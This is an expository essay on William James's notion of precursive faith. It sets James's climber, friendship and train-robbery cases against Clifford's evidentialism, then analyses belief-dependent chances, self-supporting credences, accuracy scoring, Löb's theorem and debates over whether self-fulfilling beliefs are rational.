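# Precursive faith: beliefs that help bring about their own truth

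## William James's cases of faith ahead of the evidence

Precursive faith is trust or belief that comes before the evidence for something and helps make that thing true. The term comes from William James (1842–1910), an American psychologist and philosopher who taught at Harvard. He noticed that some facts about people depend on what they already believe. Two strangers become friends because one of them assumed from the start that the other would like him, and an army holds together because each soldier expects the rest to do their part. Philosophers have argued about such cases for more than a century because the cases seem to break a rule that most careful people accept, that belief should be based on evidence and not on wishes.

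To believe a proposition, in the plain sense, is to take it to be true. Confidence also comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences and write as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Somebody who thinks rain a little more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain without believing outright that it will rain. James thought that people could seldom act on such degrees in practical life. In *Some Problems of Philosophy* (1911), he imagines a one-half probability that a friend is waiting in Boston. Nobody can act on that probability by travelling only as far as the bridge. A person must either stay at home or go, and going means acting as if the friend were there. James therefore measured belief by conduct and treated it mostly as all or nothing.

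### Clifford's rule

Evidentialism is the view that whether one may believe something depends only on one's evidence that it is true. Its most famous defender was the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford (1845–1879). According to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*, Clifford presented his case to the Metaphysical Society, a London discussion club, in 1876 and published a revised version the next year. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), he wrote that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

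Clifford's reasons were social. People inherit a common stock of beliefs and pass it on, so nobody's belief is a private matter. A single unfounded belief may do little damage, and may even be true, but he thought that each one makes its holder more credulous, and that a credulous man teaches his neighbours to be careless about what they tell him. He feared that society would lose the habit of testing things. He also thought that being right by luck does not excuse an unfounded belief, and illustrated this with a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old ship.

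Clifford's rule is strict about belief, but he held that we often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, because acting and watching the results is how we get better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* notes that his considered position may have been milder than his slogan, but the slogan made him the standard example of a strict evidentialist.

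James answered him in "The Will to Believe", a lecture to the philosophical clubs of Yale and Brown that he published in June 1896. He had a personal stake in the question. In 1870, after a collapse in which he considered suicide, the twenty-eight-year-old James decided to believe in his own freedom without objective evidence for it, and he began to recover, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William James*. In *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897), which includes the lecture, he concedes that most of mankind needs "criticism and caution, not faith", but he thought his academic audiences had the opposite weakness.

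### The climber

James presented his best-known case before the lecture, in an 1880 address to the Harvard Philosophical Club that he later reprinted as part of the essay "The Sentiment of Rationality". He imagines that he is climbing in the Alps and can escape from a bad position only by a terrible leap. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. If hope and confidence make him sure of landing, they steady his feet and he gets across. If fear prevails, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, jumps in despair, misses his foothold and falls. James concludes that the wise course is to believe what one desires, because the belief is one of the conditions of getting it.

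Both climbers turn out to be right, since the confident one lives and the doubter falls. "The only difference", James writes, "is that to believe is greatly to your advantage." This remark weakens his case more than he seems to notice. If either attitude would prove correct, the climber cannot use correctness to choose between them, and chooses confidence out of a wish to stay alive. An evidentialist could accept every detail of the story and still ask whether the confidence is reasonable or merely useful.

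James's story is also inconsistent about how much the belief contributes. He first says that the leap without confidence "would perhaps have been impossible", but a few lines later he calls the belief "indispensable". It is much easier to accept that a belief improves the odds of success than that success is impossible without it.

James limited this reasoning to facts that depend partly on a contribution from the believer, where the contribution requires a certain energy and the energy requires some faith in the result. If any of these conditions is missing, desire should play no part in the belief. Whether a lamp is lit depends on the person at the switch, for example, but pressing a switch takes no faith. We contribute nothing to the movements of the stars or the facts of past history, and James says that in such cases preference "can only obscure the judgment".

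James is less fair to Clifford. He suggests that the climber who falls may have just read *The Ethics of Belief* and concluded that it is sinful to act on an unverified assumption. Clifford had said nearly the opposite. A climber who followed him could weigh the chances, see that the leap was the best option and jump without the fatal hesitation, but Clifford would not let him make himself sure of landing. So the case counts against Clifford only if being sure steadies the climber's legs more than a prompt decision to jump would. James asserts this but offers no evidence for it.

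James used the story again in an 1895 essay, "Is Life Worth Living?", where the climber makes one of two possible universes true by his trust or his mistrust. There, as in the earlier address, the story leads up to the larger question of whether the optimist or the pessimist is right about life. In the 1880 version, James uses *M* for the whole world minus one thinker's reaction to it, and *x* for that reaction and its results. A verdict on life has to cover *M* + *x*. If *M* contains a great deal of misery, a man who despairs and kills himself adds an *x* that makes the total as bad as he thought it was. Another man, faced with the same *M*, fights the misery, finds a stern joy in doing so, and adds an *x* that makes the total good. James infers that *M* alone cannot settle which of them is right before they act. In a footnote he adds that none of this requires free will, because even in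 a predetermined universe the belief is one of the earlier conditions that help to produce the result.

James's argument about the mountain leap applies less closely to the worth of life than his notation suggests. How well a person bears their troubles is a large part of whether their life is good, so their attitude has a great deal of influence. By contrast, the width of the gap on the mountain is fixed, and confidence can only add to what the climber's legs could already do.

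### The friend and the passengers

In James's 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*, the belief works through other people, whereas the climber acts alone. Whether you like me, James observes, often depends on whether I meet you half-way, assume that you must like me, and show trust. My assumption changes how I behave, and you respond to the behaviour. If I stand aloof until you have given me proof, "ten to one your liking never comes". He adds the examples of a man who wins promotion because he already takes risks for it, and a suitor who wins a woman by insisting that she must love him. The last example has aged badly, and it shows a weakness that the others share, which is that James counts the people who succeeded and leaves out those who acted on the same faith and failed.

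James argues that any social body is what it is because each member does his duty in the trust that the others will do theirs. When many independent people achieve something together, the result is, in his words, a consequence of "the precursive faith in one another of those immediately concerned". The faith is "precursive", or running ahead, because it comes before the fact that would justify it. His examples include a government, an army, a commercial system, a ship and an athletic team.

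James uses a train robbery to show how a lack of faith can cause failure. A few highwaymen loot a whole train of individually brave passengers because each passenger fears that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone backs him up. If each believed that the whole carriage would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains.

The robbery differs from the leap in a way that James passes over. The climber's own confidence may be enough to carry him over, but a passenger who is alone in believing that the whole carriage will rise stands up by himself and gets shot. Resistance succeeds only if many passengers share the belief, and each of them needs some reason to think that the others share it. The robbers have such a reason, since they "can count on one another". Precursive faith is therefore not a virtue in itself, since in this story the criminals are the ones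 who have it.

James also claims too much when he calls cooperation a "pure consequence" of precursive faith, because armies have officers and punishments, and commerce has courts. His examples support the weaker claim in the same passage, that without mutual trust people achieve nothing together and do not even try.

### Trust in an unfinished world

Near the end of his life, James applied the idea to the world as a whole. His posthumous book *Some Problems of Philosophy* has an appendix called "Faith and the Right to Believe". It was a syllabus for his students, and he left a note asking for it to be included. It describes what James calls a melioristic universe, one that is neither doomed nor certain to succeed. This universe consists of many independent powers, and the more of them work for its success, the more it succeeds.

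Someone living in such a world can wait for evidence and meanwhile do nothing, mistrust the other powers and let things fail, trust them and do his best, or waver between these attitudes. James recommends trust, and says that waiting may in practice be indistinguishable from mistrust. He writes of the perfected world, "Only through our precursive trust in it can it come into being."

James's logic is neater here than in his popular lectures. He starts from the conditional statement that the world will reach perfection if we and the other powers all do our best. To conclude that it will, he needs a second premise, that we and the other powers do our best. We can make our part of that premise true by acting. James admits that the other powers may refuse, in which case our labour is wasted, but in the climber story he never acknowledges that a confident man can fall.

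James also answers the objection that this reasoning is circular because the trust is justified by a result that exists only because of the trust. He says the circle is no more vicious than a ring of poles that stand by leaning on one another. The comparison answers the logical objection, since such a ring can stand. But it doesn't solve the passengers' difficulty, because the first pole to lean has nothing to lean on.

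The same appendix contains what he calls the "faith-ladder". A person first finds some view of the world not absurd, then thinks that it may be true, that it ought to be true, and that it must be true, and finally resolves that it shall be true, "at any rate true for me". James acknowledges that these steps are not a chain of inferences. They describe how people come to hold their larger convictions. Unlike the mountain case, where confidence steadies the climber's legs and so helps him succeed, the ladder includes no step by which the belief helps make itself true.

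### A wide thesis and a narrow one

That gap runs through the 1896 lecture as well, because James defends two claims there and slides from one to the other.

James's wide thesis is that our "passional nature", meaning our hopes, fears and loyalties, may and must settle certain questions that evidence cannot. He restricts it to genuine options, which are choices between two hypotheses where both seem like real possibilities to the person, the person cannot avoid choosing, and the choice is momentous, meaning that the stakes are high and the opportunity will not come again. Choosing whether to go out with or without an umbrella is not a genuine option, because one can avoid the choice by staying at home. An invitation to join the explorer Nansen's expedition to the North Pole is momentous, because it would probably be the only such chance.

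James's argument for the wide thesis is about risk. He distinguishes two aims, gaining truth and avoiding error, which can conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also misses every truth. Leaving a genuine option open therefore means choosing to risk missing a truth rather than risk being wrong, and he thinks this choice is as much a matter of passion as any belief. He grants that suspending judgement is the right policy in natural science, where it matters little whether one accepts a theory early.

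Unlike that argument, the narrow thesis requires the belief to affect the fact. On this thesis, it is absurd to condemn faith for running ahead of the evidence where "faith in a fact can help create the fact". The climber, the friend and the passengers are all cases of this kind. They give little support to the wide thesis, because a defence of beliefs that influence their own truth does not cover beliefs without that influence. A case can fall under the narrow thesis without being a genuine option. Making a new acquaintance is rarely momentous, yet assuming that the other person will be welcoming can still help to make them so.

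Commentators disagree about what kind of argument the lecture makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* presents it as perhaps the best-known example of an argument from benefits that come whether or not the belief is true. The entry's *Notes to Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* acknowledge that others think the benefits James has in mind depend on the belief's truth.

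James wants to extend his argument to religion, and he anticipates the objection that his social examples are "childish human cases" with no bearing on it. He replies by going back to the wide thesis. Religion, he argues, is a forced and momentous option, so the sceptic who waits loses the good of it, if it is true, as surely as the man who denies it. He then returns to the example of the friend, suggesting that the universe may have a personal side and that evidence of it may never come to anyone who refuses to meet it half-way. The two cases differ because your liking did not exist until I trusted you, whereas a god who shows himself only to the trusting exists already. Faith would give the believer access to evidence of that god without helping to make his existence true.

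In "Is Life Worth Living?", James tentatively extends the narrow thesis to religion. He argues that faith in the goodness of this life can verify itself by relying on faith in an unseen world. On whether faith in the unseen world can also verify itself, he writes, "Who knows?" He suggests only that the unseen world's existence may depend in part on our response to it, so that God himself "may draw vital strength" from human fidelity. This is a conjecture about God, and the climber example is no evidence for it. The narrow thesis does not depend on this conjecture, and the rest of this report focuses on the narrow thesis.

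## How a belief can change the chance that it is true

James never settled how much the climber's confidence contributes to his leap, which matters a good deal for whether the confidence is reasonable. The chance function, *f*, gives the chance that a proposition is true when a person's credence in it is *x*. (This *x* is unrelated to the *x* in James's *M* + *x*.) If a climber who thinks himself 40% likely to land would land half the time, then f(0.4) = 0.5. A proposition is belief-dependent if *f* takes different values for different credences.

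The chance function describes what a credence causes, which is easy to confuse with what is correlated with it. Strong climbers are more confident than weak ones and also land their jumps more often, so a survey of climbers would find that confidence goes with success even if it contributed nothing. To find *f* for one climber, we would have to vary only his confidence, keeping his leg strength and the gap the same. *Impermissible Self-Rationalizing Pessimism* (Nottelmann and de Bruin, 2019) describes someone who promises to meet a friend in Venice in a week and reliably keeps such promises. The traveller believes that the trip will happen, and it does, but the promise causes both the belief and the trip.

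Nottelmann and de Bruin also set out the steps by which a belief can help make itself true. A person adopts the belief and behaves differently because of it, the surroundings respond to the behaviour, and the response gives the person more evidence for the belief. Their example is Marc, a psychology student of normal ability who decides, for no good reason, that he will never do well at statistics. Whenever a problem takes more than modest effort, he treats the difficulty as a sign that the subject is beyond him. He hands in most of his homework largely blank, learns little and gets poor grades, which he then counts as further proof. James wrote about trust, but doubt can work through the same steps. The climber's case is shorter than Marc's because he jumps only once and gets no feedback along the way.

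### Four ways a chance can depend on a belief

The simplest chance function is flat, meaning that *f* has the same value for every credence. For example, nobody's credence that there will be an eclipse next year affects whether it happens. The same is true of James's examples of the stars and the facts of past history.

In most of the human cases, the chance that the belief is true rises with the credence but never reaches 1, because other things also matter. The strength of the climber's legs and the width of the gap limit how much confidence can help with the jump. A student's belief that she will pass may keep her studying, but the exam may still cover chapters she skipped.

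Sometimes believing a proposition is enough to make it true, so that f(1) = 1. Nottelmann and de Bruin call a belief that guarantees its own truth "auto-alethic", a term they take from the philosopher Andrew Reisner. "I have at least one belief" is a trivial example. They also imagine a brain state that a person enters simply by believing that he is in it. He would always be right, but he would have no evidence for his belief unless he knew about the mechanism. They consider auto-alethic beliefs exotic compared with pessimism like Marc's, which makes failure likely but not certain, and supplies plenty of evidence for it.

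Finally, a belief can undermine itself, in which case *f* falls as the credence rises. This happens when a student studies less the surer he is of passing. Nottelmann and de Bruin imagine a person whose brain responds to the belief "I will be happy in two minutes" with robust feelings of happiness and then, within a minute, sudden death. The belief is false, even though it gives him excellent evidence that it is true.

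One probability cannot describe a belief-dependent proposition, because the chance that it is true varies with your credence in it. Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* illustrates this with a toothbrush. You have good evidence that you will use yours again, since you are a month away from buying a new one, and good evidence that if you strongly believed you would never use it again, you would throw it away and make the belief true. Marxen defines a class of propositions like "I will never use this toothbrush again", which are improbable overall (below 0.2, say) but would be probable (above 0.8) if you believed them. The overall probability is an average of the values of *f*, weighted by how likely you are to hold each credence. Suppose that you have a 1% chance of coming to believe the toothbrush proposition, that the belief would certainly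 make itself true, and that without the belief the proposition has a 2% chance of being true. The overall probability is then about 3%, even though *f*(1) = 1.

### Credences that support themselves

Someone who knows their own chance function *f* can check whether a credence x is self-supporting, meaning that f(x) = x and the credence equals the chance it creates. If *f* is 0.3 at every credence, the only self-supporting credence is 0.3, which is the ordinary advice to match one's confidence to the odds. For the complacent student, suppose that f(x) = 1 − x. If he is 90% sure of passing, he has a 10% chance. His only self-supporting credence is 0.5.

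If *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in credence never makes the chance jump, then at least one credence supports itself. On a graph of *f* with credence along the bottom and chance up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal. At credence 0 the graph is on or above the diagonal, because no chance is lower than 0. At credence 1 it is on or below the diagonal, because no chance is higher than 1. Since the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there f(x) = x.

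In 1954, economists used the same idea to answer the worry that correct public forecasts might be impossible in social science, because publishing a forecast can change what people do. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon considered election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises their reasoning with the equation p = R(P), where *P* is the published prediction, *p* is what then happens, and *R* describes how people react. If *R* is continuous and its values stay within fixed bounds, a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that R(P) = P for some prediction *P*. The diagonal argument is the simplest case of that theorem.

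Suppose, for example, that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but that she loses one point to sympathy for the underdog for every four points that a published poll puts her above 50%. If a pollster publishes 60%, she gets 57.5%, so the poll is wrong. If he publishes 58%, she loses two points and gets 58%, as forecast. The only accurate forecast he can publish is therefore 58%, which would have been wrong if he had not published it.

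This result proves that a correct prediction exists but doesn't show how to find it. As Palacio-Vera points out, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole of *R*, including how far the public will believe him, and may never learn it. James's climber has a similar problem. He is in effect making a forecast to himself, and since he has never made such a leap, he knows little about his own *f*.

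Later economists disagreed about how widely the result holds. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one correct public prediction of a social event exists in most cases, even when such predictions are self-defeating. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found in a model of trade under uncertainty that a statistically correct prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

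Palacio-Vera adds that much depends on whether people are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, or "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam there are hermits, and depositors who join a bank run are trackers. If everybody is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public prediction can be correct in his model even when no private one can, because announcing the prediction brings about the predicted outcome. James's train passengers are also trackers, but they have no forecaster.

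If *f* is not continuous, there may be no credence that supports itself. In the logician Raymond Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987), every native of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe I'm a knight." If the visitor comes to believe that he is a knight, the statement is false and the native is a knave. If the visitor never believes it, the statement is true and the native is a knight. The chance that the native is a knight therefore drops from 1 to 0 at whatever credence amounts to believing it. The graph of *f* jumps over the diagonal without touching it, so no credence supports itself. The visitor can avoid a false belief by remaining undecided, but then he fails to believe something true.

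### Scoring a credence that changes the odds

A self-supporting credence fits the chance that it creates, but that doesn't tell us how accurate it is. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared gap between the credence and the outcome, and lower scores are better. A climber with credence *x* gets (1 − x)² if he lands and x² if he falls. He lands with chance f(x), so his expected score is

f(x)(1 − x)² + (1 − f(x))x².

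When we multiply this out, two terms cancel and leave

f(x) − 2x f(x) + x².

The same quantity equals (x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x)). The first term measures the mismatch between the climber's credence and his actual chance, and it is zero when his credence supports itself. The second measures how unpredictable the leap is. It is largest, at 0.25, when the chance is one half, and zero when the result is certain. Nobody can change how unpredictable an eclipse is, so the best credence about one is the credence that matches the chance. The climber's credence affects both terms, so he may be able to improve his score by misjudging his chances, if the misjudgement makes the result more predictable.

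The table gives the chance of landing, followed by the expected Brier score, for three imaginary climbers. The first has f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x. The second has f(x) = x. The third has a 0.1 chance of landing at any credence below 0.5 and a 0.9 chance at any credence of 0.5 or above.

| Credence | Climber 1: chance, score | Climber 2: chance, score | Climber 3: chance, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0, 0 | 0.10, 0.10 |
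| 0.1 | 0.35, 0.29 | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.10, 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.55, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.90, 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60, 0.24 | 0.60, 0.24 | 0.90, 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.75, 0.21 | 0.90, 0.09 | 0.90, 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 1, 0 | 0.90, 0.10 |

### A climber whom confidence helps a little

The climber's chance of landing is f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x, where x is his credence that he will land, so raising his credence from 0 to 1 raises the chance from 30% to 80%. His only self-supporting credence is 0.6, the solution of x = 0.3 + 0.5x, and its expected score is 0.24.

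He does better, however, if he is certain. His chance rises to 0.8 and his score improves to 0.20. His expected score simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1x, so every increase in confidence improves it. But a certain climber is overconfident, because he has no doubt that he will land and yet falls one time in five. If he knew his own chance function, he could not stay certain without ignoring it. He would see that his real chance was 0.8 and lower his credence to that, which would reduce his chance to 0.7. Lowering his credence again would reduce his chance to 0.65, and so on towards 0.6. Each correction is reasonable, but together they would lower his chance of survival by 20 percentage points.

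Certainty is the best credence here partly because the Brier score is the measure of accuracy. The logarithmic score, another common measure, gives an infinite penalty for being certain of something false, so it rules out certainty for a climber who might fall. But the best credence under that measure is about 0.82, which gives a chance of success of about 0.71, so the climber still scores best by overestimating his chance.

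Some philosophers treat accuracy as the fundamental good in matters of belief. Konek and Levinstein call this position accuracy-first epistemology in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. This climber is a difficult case for these philosophers because his more accurate credence doesn't match his actual odds. Whether a belief can be rational by their standard is a separate question from whether it is accurate. The difficulty for James is that this climber can get the full benefit of confidence only if he doesn't know, or doesn't think about, how much it helps.

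### A climber whose chance equals his confidence

The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes the climber with f(x) = x in "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013). In her case "Leap", a man stands at the edge of a chasm, and his chance of getting across equals his credence that he will. The graph of *f* is the diagonal itself, so every credence matches the chance it produces. If he is 20% sure, he has a 20% chance, and if he is 70% sure, 70%. He can know everything about the chasm, his legs and his own psychology without learning which credence to have.

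His expected score is x(1 − x), which is worst at 0.5 and perfect at 0 and 1. Accuracy therefore gives him a reason to avoid the middle, but it doesn't help him choose between certainty that he will land and certainty that he will fall, because either would be exactly right. In this case the only difference between them is, as James remarked, the advantage of believing.

But *f* is implausible for a physical leap. If f(1) = 1, a man certain of success would clear a gap of any width. *f* is more plausible when the outcome is mostly up to the believer, such as whether he will get out of bed early tomorrow. Even then, it is extreme to assume that a 1% change in confidence changes the chance by exactly 1%.

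### A climber with a threshold

The third climber has a 10% chance of landing if his credence is below 0.5 and a 90% chance if it is 0.5 or more. Perhaps he hesitates and trembles when his credence is low, as James describes, and jumps cleanly when it is high. Two credences, 0.1 and 0.9, support themselves because each equals the chance of landing that it produces. Each has an expected score of 0.09, and no other credence scores as well, so he cannot use accuracy to choose between them.

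This is James's strongest case, because the confident climber makes no mistake. He can know his whole chance function and hold a credence of 0.9 that matches his chance. The climber with f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x has to overrate himself to get the most out of confidence, and Greaves's man needs an unbelievable chance function. The third climber only needs confidence to make a large difference to his performance, which experiments can test. He doesn't even need to follow James's advice and be sure of landing, because certainty would add nothing to his chance and would slightly worsen his score, to 0.10.

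A doubter with the same physical ability on the same ledge makes no mistake either. If he starts with a credence of 0.3, he can work out that his chance of success is 0.1 and lower his credence to match. His new credence is accurate, so further reasoning about his chances won't change it. He needs a different kind of reason to switch to 0.9, and his wish to live is an obvious one. James's claim that desire may decide the matter fits this case, because the evidence supports whichever of the two credences the climber already has.

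The sudden jump at 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy but isn't essential. A smooth S-shaped curve that is low at the left and high at the right would cross the diagonal three times. The lower and upper crossings would be stable, because a climber whose credence strayed a little from either would return to it by adjusting his credence to match his chance of success. The middle crossing would be unstable, because a little extra confidence would raise his chance by more than it raised his credence, and adjusting his credence to match would raise it further.

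The exact tie in accuracy is a coincidence, however. The expected score at any self-supporting credence is x(1 − x), which is the same for 0.1 and 0.9 because they are equally far from one half. If confidence could raise the climber's chance only to 0.7, a credence of 0.7 would support itself with a score of 0.21, but the doubter's 0.1 would still score 0.09. The doubter would then be more accurate, because his fall is easier to predict than the confident climber's landing. Few people would think this a good reason for the climber to doubt himself. James's argument requires two credences that each match the chance they produce, and without the tie it works only if other considerations can outweigh accuracy.

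### Löb's theorem and the doctor's promise

The climbers' confidence affects their chances, but it doesn't follow from anything they know. Under strict enough conditions, accepting that a belief would make itself true is enough to produce the belief, as a consequence of Löb's theorem. Martin Hugo Löb proved the theorem while answering Leon Henkin's question about mathematical sentences that assert their own provability. If a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true", then it can prove *p*.

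In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan replaces the system that proves sentences with a reasoner who believes them. A man is thinking of visiting an island for a cure in its sulphur baths and mineral waters. His family doctor, whom he trusts, tells him that if he believes the cure will work, it will. If he is the right kind of reasoner, this is enough to make him believe the cure will work.

Smullyan's conditions on the reasoner are these:

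- He believes every tautology, meaning every statement that is true by its logical form alone, and whenever he believes *X* and believes "if *X* then *Y*", he also believes *Y*.
- He knows that his beliefs combine in this way.
- Whenever he believes something, he also believes that he believes it.
- He knows that he notices his own beliefs in this way.
- For any proposition *q*, he can find a proposition *p* that he believes to be equivalent to "if I ever believe *p*, then *q*".

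Smullyan calls someone who meets all the conditions except the one about *p* and *q* a reasoner of type 4. The condition about *p* and *q* allows for self-reference, and a type 4 reasoner who also meets it is "reflexive". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists equivalent requirements in the notation of modal logic, the logic of operators such as "it is provable that" and "the agent believes that".

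To see how the conditions produce the belief, let *S* be the sentence "If I ever believe *S*, the cure will work." The patient reasons that if he believed *S*, he would notice that he did and conclude from *S* that the cure will work. The doctor has told him that if he believes in the cure, it will work. He therefore concludes that if he ever believes *S*, the cure will work. This is *S* itself, so he now believes *S*. He notices that he believes it and concludes that the cure will work.

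The patient learns nothing about the water in this argument. His belief makes itself true if the doctor is right, but it may well be false if the doctor is wrong, even though the patient has reasoned flawlessly. The argument does not require the belief to have any real influence. A reasoner who accepted "if I believe that the star is a hundred light years away, then it is" would come to believe that the star is a hundred light years away. Smullyan therefore calls a reasoner "modest" if he accepts "if I believe *p*, then *p* is true" only when he already believes *p*. Löb's theorem implies that every reflexive reasoner of type 4 is modest, so one who thought himself incapable of any false belief would end up believing everything, including contradictions.

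In James's story of the climber, the confident man and the doubter both turn out to be right. If we take the story to mean that each belief guarantees its own truth, a reflexive reasoner of type 4 cannot accept all of it about himself without contradiction. Suppose he is standing on the ledge and accepts both "if I believe that I will land, I will" and "if I believe that I will fall, I will". By Löb's theorem, he comes to believe both that he will land and that he will fall.

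The contradiction doesn't arise for the climber with a threshold, because he accepts only that confidence would give him a 90% chance, which is weaker than "if I believe it, it is true". Real climbers also fall short of Smullyan's conditions, because people do not notice everything they believe or draw every conclusion that follows from it. A frightened man can trust his doctor completely, accept that belief would cure him, and still not believe that he will get well. Ahrenbach argues that people can reason about sentences that refer to themselves, so self-reference isn't the obstacle. He concludes that the usual logics of belief cannot describe human-like reasoners, because those logics combine Löb's conditions with an axiom that the believer is consistent, and he proposes weaker logics.

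## Whether being true if believed makes a belief rational

A self-supporting credence matches the chance that it creates, but that does not settle whether anyone may hold it. Some philosophers think that a belief is rational if it would be true once held. Their argument is short:

1. Belief aims at truth.
2. This belief would be true if I held it.
3. Therefore I may hold it.

The "may" refers to epistemic rationality, which concerns truth and evidence, not what a person wants. Everybody agrees that James's climber has a practical reason to be confident, since confidence may save his life. This argument is meant to give him a reason that an evidentialist would recognise, and that he would have even if he did not care whether he lived.

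Philosophers tend to discuss the argument with far-fetched examples, because these make the second premise certain. In an example from Antill's (2016) *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, an eccentric millionaire comes to your door and credibly offers you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. Whether you believe that you will be a millionaire or that you won't, you will be right.

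### The best case for the belief

According to Antill, the fullest defence is in David Velleman's book *Practical Reflection* (1989). Velleman thinks the rules of evidence exist to help us reach the truth. They may well require us to drop a belief that has no evidence, but a rule against forming a belief we know would be true would defeat that purpose. James spoke of faith running ahead of the evidence, but Velleman says a self-fulfilling belief runs toward the evidence, because once you hold it, your holding it is excellent evidence that it is true.

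The philosopher James Joyce cites William James in a 2007 article that Marxen quotes. Joyce grants that believing something antecedently improbable usually indicates an epistemic failing, but he thinks that "wishful thinking can be legitimate for beliefs that are self-fulfilling prophecies". Raleigh's *Another Argument against Uniqueness* relies on the principle that, roughly, a person may rationally hold a belief if she knows it would be true if she held it. The principle is hard to resist when the knowledge is certain. In *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, Tal and Silva ask how it could be irrational to believe something when we know that the belief could not be mistaken.

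Andrew Reisner uses a thought experiment to attack evidentialism. *Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* (2017), a class handout, describes it in detail. A computer reads Alice's beliefs perfectly, and she has to predict the number that will appear on its screen. If she believes it will be a particular number, and that number is zero or above, the computer halves it, adds one and shows the result. If her number is negative, the computer subtracts one instead of adding it. If she has no such belief, or more than one, the screen shows 16. Alice knows all this.

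If Alice expects 10, she will see 6. She will see the number she expects only if it is 2 or −2, so these numbers correspond to the climber's self-supporting credences. Alice doesn't know which number she will come to believe in, and Reisner infers that she has no evidence about which one will appear. Yet it seems permissible for her to believe in 2 and permissible for her to believe in −2, but not to believe in any other number or to suspend judgement. If that is right, something other than evidence gives her a reason to believe.

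The handout raises several doubts about this. Alice could believe something vaguer, such as that an even number will appear. The screen would then show 16, and she would be right without having chosen between 2 and −2. In a variant, the computer adds one to whatever number she believes will appear, so no belief in a particular number can come true. If she suspends judgement, she can work out that the number will be 16. Reisner's reasoning would forbid every attitude she could take to the number. The handout proposes that she should suspend judgement at first and accept having no stable view. But if that is acceptable here, it's less clear why she must settle on 2 or −2 in the original game.

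### Rain in Canberra

The argument also supports a strong form of permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes permit more than one attitude. Opponents of permissivism accept the uniqueness thesis, which *The Uniqueness Thesis* (Titelbaum and Kopec 2016) defines roughly as the claim that there is a unique rational response to any body of evidence. The paper describes a case in which God offers to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe that it will, and to keep it dry if you believe that it won't. Each belief is certain to be true if you hold it, so each is surely justified. Your evidence is the same whichever you choose, so the uniqueness thesis is false.

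Many permissivists would hesitate to go this far. Antill's *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018) contrasts this conclusion with milder versions of permissivism, in which two people may reasonably disagree because they weigh the evidence by different standards. In the Canberra case, one person with one set of standards may believe either that it will rain or that it won't. Antill notes that almost everyone outside this debate rejects this view.

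Something must still lead the believer to one of the two beliefs, and Velleman holds that the believer may adopt whichever he prefers. But Bernard Williams argued that nobody can knowingly believe at will, because believing something means taking it to be true, and a person can't do that if he knows he acquired the belief regardless of its truth. Velleman replies by distinguishing, following Barbara Winters, between keeping a belief and acquiring one. A person can't keep a belief that he thinks has no connection with its truth, but he may be able to acquire a belief by choice if he will have good evidence for it as soon as he has it. A self-fulfilling belief meets that condition.

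### Acquiring a true belief and believing what is true

Antill objects that the first premise is ambiguous. The claim that belief aims at truth may mean that you should try to end up with true beliefs, or that you should try to find out whether a proposition is true and believe it if it is. These aims nearly always go together, because to find out whether your belief about a mountain's height would be true, you have to find out how high the mountain is. But in the millionaire's case, you know that you will have a true belief whatever you conclude, without knowing whether you will be a millionaire.

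If belief has the second aim, the argument fails, because your evidence doesn't show that the proposition is true. Antill contrasts belief with choosing a drink. If you're thirsty, lemonade and iced tea may be equally good, so your reasons may permit either one. But "it will rain" and "it will not rain" cannot both be true. A reason good enough to show that it will rain must also rule out that it will stay dry, and God's offer does not do that. Muralidharan (2021), in *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions*, defends uniqueness on similar grounds. He argues that epistemic rationality is about tracking truths that do not depend on the mind, so it doesn't govern how people form beliefs in such cases, and they are therefore not counterexamples to uniqueness.

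Antill also doubts that a preference could break the tie. When your moral reasons permit you to volunteer at either a hospital or a soup kitchen, you can sensibly choose the hospital because you would like to learn first aid, since that counts in favour of volunteering there, but not because you love Sophocles. Similarly, he argues, when the reasons for two beliefs are tied, only something that bears on their truth can break the tie, and the fact that a million dollars would be pleasant is irrelevant to that.

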